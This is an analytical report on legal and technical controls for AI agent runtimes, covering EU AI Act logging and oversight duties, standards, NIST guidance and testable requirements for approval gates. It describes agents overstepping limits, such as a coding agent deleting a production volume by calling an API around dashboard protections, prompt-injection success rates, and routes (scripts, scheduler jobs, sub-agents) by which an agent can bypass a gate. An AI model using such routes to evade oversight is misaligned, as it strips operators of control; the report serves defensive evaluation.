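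The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI in products already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also mentions credit assessment and law enforcement.

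*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the product route. An AI system now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience don't qualify. An agent that decides when to halt a lift would therefore probably count as a safety component, while one that books the lift's maintenance visits probably wouldn't.

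Neither route makes the shop's refund agent or a coding agent like the one at PocketOS high-risk, because the classification depends on an agent's intended use, not on the damage it could do. But if the shop uses the same runtime and model for an agent that reads job applications and rejects candidates, that agent is high-risk. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. The exemption might cover an agent that only schedules interviews, but would not cover one that ranks applicants.

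### Providers, deployers and runtime vendors

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a shop that builds a recruitment agent and uses it only in-house is both provider and deployer.

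The maker of a general agent runtime usually isn't the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25 of the 2024 text, a company that turns a general system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. The article also requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers of tools and components on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for free and open-source components. The Act is therefore likely to affect a runtime vendor mainly through its customers' contracts, and a company that builds on an open-source framework may have no supplier to ask for that information and access.

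### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, amendments delaying them took effect on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

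Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Article 111(2) of the 2024 text exempts most systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas reports that the amendments clarify this grace period. The exemption suits agents poorly because a vendor may replace the model, add tools and rewrite the instructions several times a year, and any of these changes might end it.

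### Automatic logs

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

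The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Giving the recruitment agent a tool for searching applicants' social media could well be such a change. A log of tool calls alone might not show when the tool was added, so the runtime would also have to record the available tools, the model version and the rules in force.

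Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. This list can be mistaken for a general minimum, as in BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, which present similar items as requirements for high-risk systems in general.

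For other systems, the level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which gives some guidance on whether to record a call's arguments. A log showing that the recruitment agent called `reject_application` 200 times, but not for whom or on what grounds, would do little to help detect discrimination. Keeping only a random sample of runs would be hard to defend for the same reason. A runtime that leaves content recording off by default could still meet the "technically allow" wording, but a company that never turned it on would probably have logs with too little detail for the three purposes.

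Article 12 is less clear about whether the log must include human decisions, because it requires relevant events to be logged without naming them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and the way people exercise oversight. The argument is persuasive for approvals, because without a record of the approval, a wrongful rejection that a manager approved would look like an error by the agent alone.

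### Keeping the logs and monitoring the agent

Article 19 of the 2024 text requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, can change the period.

Microsoft's Durable Task extension deletes a session's history after 14 idle days by default, so a company that used this history as its log would lose it more than five months before the required six months were up.

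The words "under their control" matter when several suppliers run parts of the agent. The Act doesn't require anyone to join the suppliers' records into one trace, or require a gateway supplier to use the same identifiers as the runtime, so the company has to arrange both by contract.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think its use presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend that use. The article sets no time limit for detecting a problem. A weekly review of traces and an alert within seconds are both monitoring, but only the alert could interrupt an agent partway through a batch of rejections.

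### Human oversight and approval

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The July amendments did not change its wording, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider could therefore ship an agent without an approval gate and instruct its customers to install one.

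The system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

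The Act requires a person to approve an action in advance only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

However, the right to disregard or reverse an output is of little use if the agent has already acted on it. A recruiter can disregard a draft rejection but not one that the applicant has read. An approval gate before `send_rejection` would preserve the recruiter's choice, and so would delaying the email, much as Railway holds deleted volumes for 48 hours. If the agent sends the email immediately, its provider would have to explain how an overseer could still reverse the decision, perhaps by reopening the application. The Act seems to permit any of these designs if it suits the risk.

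### Automation bias

Article 14 addresses the reviewer's inattention only indirectly. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the Act's explicit mention of this bias and find that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither duty limits how many mistakes overseers may approve.

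A warning on the approval screen might therefore partly satisfy the requirement but do little for safety, since people in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight personnel should be able to interpret outputs correctly and override them when necessary. These abilities depend as much on the people as on the software, so inspecting the approval screen can't establish them.

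A trial with planted errors would be better evidence than a training certificate alone. Suppose the shop mixes 20 clearly wrong rejections into 200 ordinary ones and its recruiters stop nine of the 20, a catch rate of 45 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 26 to 66 per cent. The Act sets no minimum catch rate, so the shop would still have to argue that this rate was good enough for decisions about people's jobs.

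### Stopping in a safe state

A stop button on an agent must end the conversation with the model and also halt other calls in the same step. The pauses in Khan's tests failed to halt those calls. Calls that have already reached an outside service may still finish after the stop.

If someone stops an agent by killing its process, a runtime built to survive crashes may load the latest checkpoint on another machine and continue the run. To prevent this, the runtime has to save the stop as part of the run's state, so that a new worker finds it and doesn't resume without permission.

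The Act doesn't define a safe state, but a reasonable reading is that if a recruiter stops the agent after 80 of 200 applications, it sends no more emails and the recruiter can find out which 80 applicants have already received one. That requires a record of completed actions, but not necessarily the ability to resume at application 81.

No article examined here requires a runtime to save state so that a run can resume. The nearest provision is probably in Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the 2024 text, providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A provider can therefore comply without checkpoints if a failed run can safely restart from the beginning, which is hard to ensure for an agent that sends emails or moves money.

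| Duty | Part of the runtime | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically (Article 12) | traces and decision records | the fields, including arguments, approver and policy version |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | storage for those records | the format, and how separate suppliers' logs fit together |
| Monitor the system and suspend risky use (Article 26) | alerts and a way to disable the agent | how quickly the deployer must notice a problem |
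| Let people override or reverse outputs (Article 14) | an approval gate, a delay or a reversing action | which calls need approval, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Let people stop the system (Article 14) | a stop that also covers parallel calls and restarts | what a safe state is, and whether the run must be recoverable |

### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards should fill some of these gaps. A harmonised European standard is one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one receives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

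ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, was close to completion in mid-2026. National standards bodies voted on the draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had just reached the final-draft stage. According to ISO/IEC's summary, the standard describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. A contract that cites the standard should name the exact edition, because a vendor could otherwise claim to follow a draft.

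ISO/IEC 24970 would not create the presumption by itself. Smith explains that the European standards refer to the international work and add an annex that maps it to the Act. For logging, the European document is prEN 18229-1, the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is listed for 30 May 2027. If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt their logs before the duties begin.

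The draft standard's headings largely follow Article 12. They cover events that help analyse hazards, events that may indicate substantial modifications, and events for monitoring by providers and deployers. Other sections cover retention, protecting logs, and continually reassessing which events to record. The only heading about the people who review results is in the part on remote biometric identification, so the final standard may leave companies to decide how to record the approval of an ordinary tool call.

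In July, the British standards body BSI published EN 18286, a related standard on quality management (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*). It could help a provider show that it has documented procedures for risk management and validation, but it would not show that a particular agent's log is complete.

### Views and planned controls from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far collected opinions on agent security and begun work on controls. In January 2026 it published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and in May it published an overview of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring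 new security threats, that these concerns hold back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They suggested that government offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

The report's abstract contains no findings on approval, logging or rollback. The respondents' agreement on principles supports treating an approval gate as a form of access control. But these are the opinions of people who chose to respond, so they can't show which adaptations work.

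NIST's planned controls for agents could eventually be more specific. They will be overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. The catalogue already covers the content of audit records, approval by two people and system recovery after a failure, and an overlay could explain how these controls apply to a tool call. However, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still lists the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases. The only overlay with a downloadable outline is for predictive AI, and that outline is a discussion draft from January 2026.

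The project's name changed on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The new name doesn't mean the controls now apply to more powerful systems. Older documents keep the old wording, so anyone searching for US guidance on agents has to try both terms.

### The October 2026 guide on incidents

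In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA set out ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that act outside their instructions. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices "may also apply to deployers". CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) also describes the federal guidance as voluntary and concerned with the sandboxes where developers test models.

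The guide recommends watching for unexpected activity, validating and securing the monitors themselves, and collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. It also calls for mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity once someone detects an incident or near-miss. Organisations should verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume, which is a stricter condition than having a valid checkpoint. A runtime that restarts agents automatically would need a way to hold a run until that work is complete.

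The guide's definitions affect which records an organisation needs. An incident involves significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify. A refund an agent issued because of planted text would not, since the guide treats attacker-directed actions as instructed. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without causing one. Some calls that a gate denies would fit this definition, so an organisation that discards records of denied calls would lose much of its evidence of near-misses.

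### Where Singapore places human approval

Singapore's guidance is more explicit about when a person should decide. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, organisations should define the points in an agent's work that require human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

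By this test, deleting a production volume would need approval and looking up an order would not. A 150-dollar refund is harder to classify, because the shop could ask for the money back but might not get it. Like the EU Act, the framework leaves such limits to the organisation, but Singapore expects the organisation to say where approval is needed. A provider under the EU Act could argue that monitoring and a stop button are enough.

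### Which texts bind, and what would show compliance

Of these texts, only the EU Act creates legal duties for private companies. It can also apply to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, as the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Under the 2024 text, fines for breaching the main duties of providers and deployers can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, with the higher figure applying to large companies. The other texts can become binding if a customer writes them into a contract.

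| Text | Whom it binds | Evidence that would show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | logs from a test run that includes known faults and a change of tools; retention settings of at least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | the same providers | instructions for overseers; a trial with planted errors; a stop during parallel calls |
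| EU AI Act, Article 26 | deployers of those systems, from the same dates | stored logs; overseers' training and authority; records of monitoring and of any suspension |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | nobody, unless a contract requires it | an assessment against a named edition |
| NIST AI 800-5 | nobody | none, because it sets no requirements |
| NIST overlays for agents | nobody yet | none until NIST publishes the controls |
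| October 2026 joint guide | nobody | shutdown drills, retained evidence and checks made before restarting an agent |
| Singapore's framework | nobody | a written list of actions that need approval, with decision records for them |

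## How to write the requirements and compare products

A runtime can meet a contract that asks only for "human approval, audit logs and recovery" and still have most of the faults described so far. Oathpost has a gate, a policy and a hash-chained log, yet an oversized integer kept a call from reaching the policy. The EU AI Act and US guidance leave most details to companies, so a buyer has to state what the runtime must do in a particular situation, how to test it, and which result counts as a pass.

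### What the cases share

| Case | Who decides | Where it catches the call | If no decision arrives | What it records | What can resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, using Cursor | unknown | unknown | unknown | no published trace | unknown |
| Claude Code, auto mode | fixed rules, then a model; the user after repeated blocks | inside the coding agent | refuses the call | optional event with the decision and its source | the conversation, and files changed with Claude's editing tools |
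| AgentCore Policy | fixed rules | gateway | not researched | session events, for rules about history | not researched |
| Agent Framework | a person, through the buyer's application | before the framework calls the function | keeps waiting | the pending call, in a checkpoint | workflows, from the last completed superstep |
| Oathpost | fixed rules | wrapper, gateway, proxy or hook | lets the call run by default | hash-chained decision record | outside its scope |

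"Not researched" marks a question to put to the vendor, not a missing feature.

All four products decide whether to allow a tool call before it runs, but none can stop a call that bypasses its gate. Their vendors could also mean different things by "support approval". In Claude Code's auto mode, a model usually approves calls. In Agent Framework, a person does, and in AgentCore, the customer has to write a rule that checks for an approval.

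### Twelve requirements

A testable requirement names an action, a condition and a result that someone can observe outside the product. "The payment service receives no refund above 100 dollars unless a listed manager has approved it" is testable because the shop can count refunds at a test payment service. The runtime's own log is weaker evidence because the same fault can affect both the gate and the log.

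| | Requirement | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gate checks, or another control blocks, every route to a listed action | Attempt a forbidden action by each route | routes checked or blocked, out of routes tried |
| 2 | The agent starts work only after the gate has refused a test call | Start the agent with its policy, then without it | starts without a working policy (target 0) |
| 3 | Listed actions do not run without a decision | Stop the decision point, crash the hook, send malformed and oversized input | unchecked calls that run (0); harmless calls refused |
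| 4 | An approval covers only the call that the approver saw | Change the amount, currency or account after approval | changed calls that run (0) |
| 5 | Only a person on the buyer's list can approve | Approve with a shared key, the agent's account and an unlisted employee's login | approvals wrongly accepted (0) |
| 6 | An approval expires at a stated time and works once | Approve late; use one approval twice | late or repeated calls that run (0) |
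| 7 | A pause also holds calls that depend on the decision | Propose a refund and its confirmation email in one step | emails sent before the decision (0) |
| 8 | Every allowed, denied and expired call leaves a complete record | Send 100 mixed calls and compare the log with the tester's own list | complete records, out of 100 |
| 9 | An investigator can follow an outside effect back to the decision that allowed it | Pause a run, resume it elsewhere, and start from the refund at the payment service | refunds that lead to the right decision and trace |
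| 10 | The buyer can detect changed and missing records | Edit one record and delete the newest five | affected records detected, out of six |
| 11 | One approved call has one outside effect | Stop the runtime after the payment but before the checkpoint | refunds per approval (1) |
| 12 | The gate's miss and false-positive rates stay within agreed limits | Run labelled calls from the buyer's own work through the gate several times | both rates, with counts; tasks completed |

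The start-up test comes from *guardscope*, a tool that measures which of an agent's actions a control checks. Before each measurement, it sends a call that the policy must deny, and it starts measuring only after the control refuses the call and records the denial. This catches a control that is running but has no working policy.

For the refund agent, a complete decision record would contain the trace and call identifiers, the tool and its arguments, the policy version, the decision, who or what made it, the time, and what the approver's screen showed. Tallam adds the chain of delegation, for instance from a user to a planning agent to the agent that makes the call. In his five-plane architecture, one component makes the decision, and the network, identity, device and data controls enforce it. Each control reports whether it enforced the decision, and the architecture combines these reports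 with the decision in one record. An investigator must also be able to tell whether a record is missing or the action never happened.

A target of zero duplicate refunds means little without the number of test attempts. If a tester stops the runtime at 20 random moments and finds no duplicate refund, the true rate of duplicates could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Stopping it once, exactly between the payment and the checkpoint, is more informative than those 20 random stops.

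### A worked test of approval

For the refund agent, requirements 4 to 6 can become one statement: the runtime pays a refund above 100 dollars only if a listed manager has approved the same order, account, amount and currency within 48 hours, and each approval permits one payment.

The tester connects the runtime to a fake payment service and starts each trial with a pending $150 refund for order A-2291. Suppose the shop tries two runtimes. Runtime A stores a hash of the approved arguments and marks the approval as used after payment. Runtime B records only the order number and that a manager approved it.

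| Trial | Refunds expected | Runtime A | Runtime B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed manager approves and nothing changes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The runtime writes 150 as 150.00 after approval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The amount changes to 1,500 after approval | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The currency changes to pounds after approval | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent requests the same refund again after payment | 1 in total | 1 | 2 |
| The agent's own account sends the approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
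| The manager approves after 49 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Runtime A passes, but Runtime B fails three trials and pays out 1,650 dollars and 150 pounds that nobody approved. On a feature list, both would get a tick for human approval, and Runtime B would even get one for named approvers.

The first two trials are needed because a runtime that never made a payment would pass most of the others. Writing 150 as 150.00 also catches runtimes that hash the raw text of the arguments, a common mistake in this kind of protection. That hash would change even though the amount had not, so the runtime has to put the arguments into a standard form before hashing them.

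Some designs let the approver change the call. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, logs whether a person approved, modified or denied an action, and Tallam's architecture also has "modify" as a possible decision. If the manager lowers the refund to 100 dollars, the hash has to cover the new amount. The runtime must also give the new amount to the model, or the agent may still promise the customer 150 dollars.

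### A worked test of coverage

For requirement 1, the shop lists the routes by which software in the agent's environment could reach the payment service, then tries to send a refund to the blocked account C-4471 through each one. If the payment service receives the refund, the route bypasses the gate. If it receives nothing and a denial is on record, the gate checked the call. If it receives nothing and no decision is on record, another control may have blocked the call, and the tester has to confirm that the attempt did not fail for an unrelated reason.

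Suppose the shop tests three set-ups. The first puts a gateway in front of its remote tools. The second also sends local tools through the gateway and blocks other network traffic from the agent's container. The third also replaces the payment credentials and stores the new ones only in the gateway.

| Route to the payment service | Gateway only | With the network block | With credentials only in the gateway |
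|---|---|---|---|
| Remote refund tool | checked | checked | checked |
| Refund tool on a local server | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Script that calls the payment service | bypassed | prevented | prevented |
| Background process that outlives the tool call | bypassed | prevented | prevented |
| Job that the agent gives to the host's scheduler | bypassed | bypassed | prevented |
| Sub-agent with its own connection | bypassed | prevented | prevented |
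| Routes checked or prevented | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Only the last set-up passes. Blocking five of the six routes isn't enough, because an agent needs only one open route. The network block doesn't stop the scheduled job, which runs outside the container. PocketOS's agent similarly bypassed the protections in Railway's dashboard by calling the API.

The 15 paths in *guardscope* are a useful starting list. They include direct file and network operations, background processes, scheduled jobs, sub-agents, and requests that a tool server sends back to the agent. *guardscope* derived from the position of each control that a plain gateway for remote tools checks one path and a coding agent's own permission system checks five. A monitor in the operating system's kernel could check 13. Five paths escape every kind of control above the kernel, so adding more of those controls does not close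 them.

The experiments tested 15 actions, which covered only four of the 15 paths. A gateway combined with the agent's permission system checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but no tool calls. Both scored seven out of 15, and together they would have covered 14. A coverage percentage should come with a list of which actions were checked, because without it a buyer could choose two controls that miss the same ones.

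Coverage also varies by rule. Shaw proposes a check before deployment that lists the interception points where each rule in a policy can apply. For the shop, this would show that a rule about network destinations can't apply at a gateway that doesn't receive the destination.

### What other comparisons measure

*guardscope* measures whether a control receives a call, but not whether the control makes the right decision. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of MCP gateway affects an agent's work. The study ran seven gateways, including AgentCore's, in their default configurations. The benchmark has 524 tasks, and the main experiments used 450 of them, some ordinary and some containing attacks.

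Four of the seven gateways, including AgentCore, give the model the full list of tools at once, while the other three let it search for tools. With GPT-5.4, agents completed 87.2 per cent of ordinary tasks with full lists and 85.1 per cent with search. Attacks planted in tools or in the agent's surroundings succeeded in 47.2 per cent of cases with full lists and 30.9 per cent with search. Almost all of that difference came from attacks planted in tools, which have fewer chances to reach the model when it uses search.

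Search also used fewer tokens when the researchers added 1,500 irrelevant tools, averaging 12,600 per turn compared with 233,300 for full lists. Most results come from a single run, so small differences between products are unreliable.

Requirement 12 includes completed tasks because an agent that can barely use its tools also fails to carry out an attacker's instructions. With the weaker GPT-5.1, indirect attacks through the Enkrypt gateway succeeded only 11.3 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the seven, but the agent completed only 23.3 per cent of ordinary tasks. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low attack rate to this collapse in task completion.

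AgentCore's indirect attack rate with GPT-5.4 was 48.7 per cent. That figure is weak evidence about its policy engine, because the study compared ways of presenting tools and did not test customers' rules. A shop with a rule against large refunds might have blocked some of these attacks, but it would have to test that itself.

Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) covers more vendors but runs no tests. The research firm compared 23 products and listed 46 vendors and offers, using public documents available on 9 November. It separates documented controls from claims, launches and previews, and treats missing public evidence as an uncertainty to resolve. Its most useful finding for buyers is that a product may list every AI system in a company yet control only some of them. Frontier also advises buyers to choose a control architecture before a console, because one console can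 display several systems that enforce rules differently. The assessment can help buyers decide which products to test, but it cannot replace the tests.

Tallam's measurements, a third kind, come from testing the core of his own architecture on 1,000 synthetic workflows. No reconstruction from the available records left out an action. This supports the design of the record, but a live agent with real services has yet to be tested and could fail in ways that the synthetic workflows did not include.

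### Microsoft's toolkit and OWASP's list

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source set of packages that checks agents' actions against written policies. It works with several frameworks, including Agent Framework and LangGraph. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* claims that the toolkit is the first to address all ten risks on a list that OWASP, a software security organisation, published in December 2025.

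| OWASP risk | Feature that Microsoft lists |
|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | classifier that judges intent |
| Tool misuse | limits on capabilities, and an MCP gateway |
| Identity abuse | cryptographic identities and trust scores |
| Supply chain risks | signed plugins |
| Code execution | privilege levels and resource limits |
| Memory poisoning | several models that vote |
| Insecure communications | encryption between agents |
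| Cascading failures | automatic cut-offs and reliability targets |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | approval by several people |
| Rogue agents | isolation, falling trust scores and a kill switch |

The list is a good reminder of what to test, but the mapping does not show how well any feature works. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which describes the toolkit before version 4.0, is more useful. According to this document, the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, a common way to hijack the agent's goal. It also does not track which credentials an agent holds, so a cryptographic identity would not have alerted PocketOS that its agent had picked up a stray token.

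The same document warns that if a developer loads no policy, the toolkit allows every action, and a dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The toolkit does refuse an action when an error occurs during policy evaluation, so it would pass a test that only crashed the policy engine, but checking requirement 2 would reveal the missing policy.

Microsoft's descriptions of the log also need testing because they seem to conflict. *Securing MCP* says the log records every attempted call, policy decision and "execution outcome", but according to the list of limitations, logs record attempts, not outcomes. The log probably shows that a call ran but not that it achieved its purpose. For a refund, the shop would still need the payment service's confirmation.

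In June 2026 Microsoft added a specification for agents' controls. It defines eight points at which software can consult a policy, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown, including one before and one after each tool call. A policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. Microsoft's conformance tests check that the .NET and Rust versions return the same decision for the same input. A shared specification makes it easier to move a policy from one framework to another.

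However, the host application has to supply the session facts, such as earlier tool calls and approvals. If it omits refunds made that morning, a rule about the daily refund total can return the same wrong answer in every programming language. A buyer should therefore ask for the conformance results and also test the whole agent.

### A fraction of a millisecond

In the toolkit's published benchmarks, evaluating one rule took a median of 0.012 milliseconds. In Oathpost, a full decision took more than 3,000 times as long, with a median of 39.5 to 91.8 milliseconds depending on the interception point.

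Microsoft's figure covers only a rule evaluated in memory, while Shaw's figures also cover the network call to the decision point, two policy engines and a record stored in a database, all on one laptop. The comparison therefore does not show that Microsoft's product is thousands of times faster. Like Microsoft's figure, Tallam's "single-digit microseconds" has a narrow scope, covering only the core of a policy engine.

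Microsoft acknowledges part of this gap. Its list of limitations gives 1 to 10 milliseconds for a network round trip in a distributed system, and 10 to 50 milliseconds for the first contact between two agents. For a single agent in one process, Microsoft describes policy evaluation time as the full overhead. That would not hold if each call had to wait until a decision record was saved to a database.

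A buyer should ask how long the runtime takes to permit a tool call after the model proposes it, including the time to store the record, under a stated number of simultaneous calls. The 99th percentile is more informative than the median because one slow decision can delay a whole run. The time a manager takes to answer should be reported separately.

### A violation rate of zero

Microsoft also reports that the toolkit allowed 0 per cent of prohibited actions in a test, compared with 26.67 per cent when only prompt instructions protected the agent. maxrave.dev's blog post *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* repeats both figures but says the exact numbers matter less than the architecture. However, those numbers are meant to be the evidence that the architecture is better.

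The test in Microsoft's *Benchmark* uses 60 prompts, of which 45 ask for something prohibited and 15 are legitimate. The prohibited requests are 15 direct commands, such as deleting a table, 15 jailbreaks that try to override the rules, and 15 appeals to false authority or emergencies. The version with only a prompt allowed 12 of the 45 prohibited requests, and the toolkit allowed none. Neither blocked any of the legitimate requests.

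However, the prompt-only version was a program that simulated a language model, with an average response time of 0.02 milliseconds, so the 26.67 per cent reflects how the developers wrote the simulation. Microsoft's description of the simulation also does not quite match the reported total of 12 missed prompts. If it caught about 80 per cent of direct commands and 30 per cent of jailbreaks, it would have missed 13 or 14 prompts before counting any of the false appeals.

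The toolkit's result of zero is real but easy to achieve on this test. Its rules allowed only database queries that read data and access to files in one directory, and all the legitimate requests were to read or list data. The test therefore didn't cover legitimate changes to data, which a refund agent makes routinely.

Even for similar prompts, zero violations in 45 attempts are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6 per cent. Zero wrongful blocks in the 15 legitimate requests are compatible with a true rate of up to 18 per cent. Because the rules are fixed, the uncertainty is mainly about requests that nobody foresaw when writing them. In tests with actual agents, the compiled rules in *NOMOS* did not prevent every violation.

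Microsoft concludes from its test that instructions alone are not a security boundary. The conclusion is sound, but the evidence for it comes from tests with real models, such as those in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, rather than from Microsoft's test.

### Claude Code, AgentCore, Agent Framework and LangGraph

| | Claude Code | AgentCore | Agent Framework | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
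| Who can decide | rules, a model or the user | fixed rules | a person, through the buyer's application | a person, where the developer adds a pause |
| Calls it leaves unchecked | most edits inside the project, in auto mode | calls that bypass the gateway | tools that the developer has not marked | steps without a pause |
| No decision | refuses if the classifier gives no verdict; continues after most hook crashes by default | denies if there are no rules; outage not researched | keeps waiting | keeps waiting |
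| Exact arguments | an approval usually covers one action; protection against changes not researched | depends on the customer's rule | the answer must match a waiting call; the buyer must protect stored arguments | matches answers to pauses by order |
| Named approver | records whether a rule or a user decided; identity not researched | not researched | the buyer must add it | not researched |
| Expiry | not researched | up to 24 hours, if the customer writes the rule | the buyer must add it | not researched |
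| Other calls during a pause | not researched | Cedar cannot pause a call | not researched | ran in Khan's tests |
| Decision record | tool, decision and source; basic fields omit the prompt's text and the rule version | can log decisions; fields not researched | no built-in approval record in Foundry | not researched |
| Trace link | sends OpenTelemetry events; link to outside effects not researched | not researched | not researched | not researched |
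| After a restart | duplicate calls not researched | not researched | repeats the interrupted superstep | repeats a paused step from its first line |
| Published error rates | missed 17% of 52 overeager actions; blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless calls | no figure for translating written rules | not researched | not researched |

The four products are not direct substitutes. A shop could use Agent Framework to wait for a manager's answer and AgentCore to enforce refund limits at the gateway. It would have to test the combination, because AgentCore does not automatically receive that answer from Agent Framework. A Dogwood rule could find the approval only if the shop made it appear as a tool result in the gateway's session history. Siddique, who created Microsoft's toolkit, proposes using it to enforce policies on agents built with Agent Framework.

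OpenAI's Codex can let a model approve actions. OpenAI's Agents SDK can pause for approval, but it had the same fault as LangGraph in Khan's tests. For both products, approver identity, expiry, tracing, decision-record fields and duplicate calls after a restart remain "not researched".

In *GatewayBench*, the Agents SDK completed fewer ordinary tasks than OpenClaw, another agent runtime, with the same model and all seven gateways. The difference is in how well the agent worked, not in how well approvals worked, but it still means a buyer should test a gateway with the runtime that will use it.

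### Whether checklists reward features over effects

A vendor can meet a checklist with features that do little. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) scores its own toolkit against a published standard and reports "5/5 requirements met (2 partial)" for agent behaviour, which counts two partly met requirements as met. Microsoft states that this is a self-assessment and not a certification, but a buyer who copies only the score into a comparison leaves that out.

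The twelve requirements measure effects, such as the number of refunds paid, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. A vendor could still tune its product to the published trials, so the buyer should keep some cases private and vary the amounts, wording and order of events. In its announcement of ASSERT, an open-source evaluation tool, Microsoft (2026) similarly argues for tests built around a company's own policies. The buyer should also repeat the tests when the model, tools or runtime version changes.

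If the shop averaged the results, Runtime B's four passes could offset an unapproved payment of $1,500. Each requirement that protects money or data should therefore be a condition of purchase, while latency and the rate of wrongful blocks can be weighed against cost.

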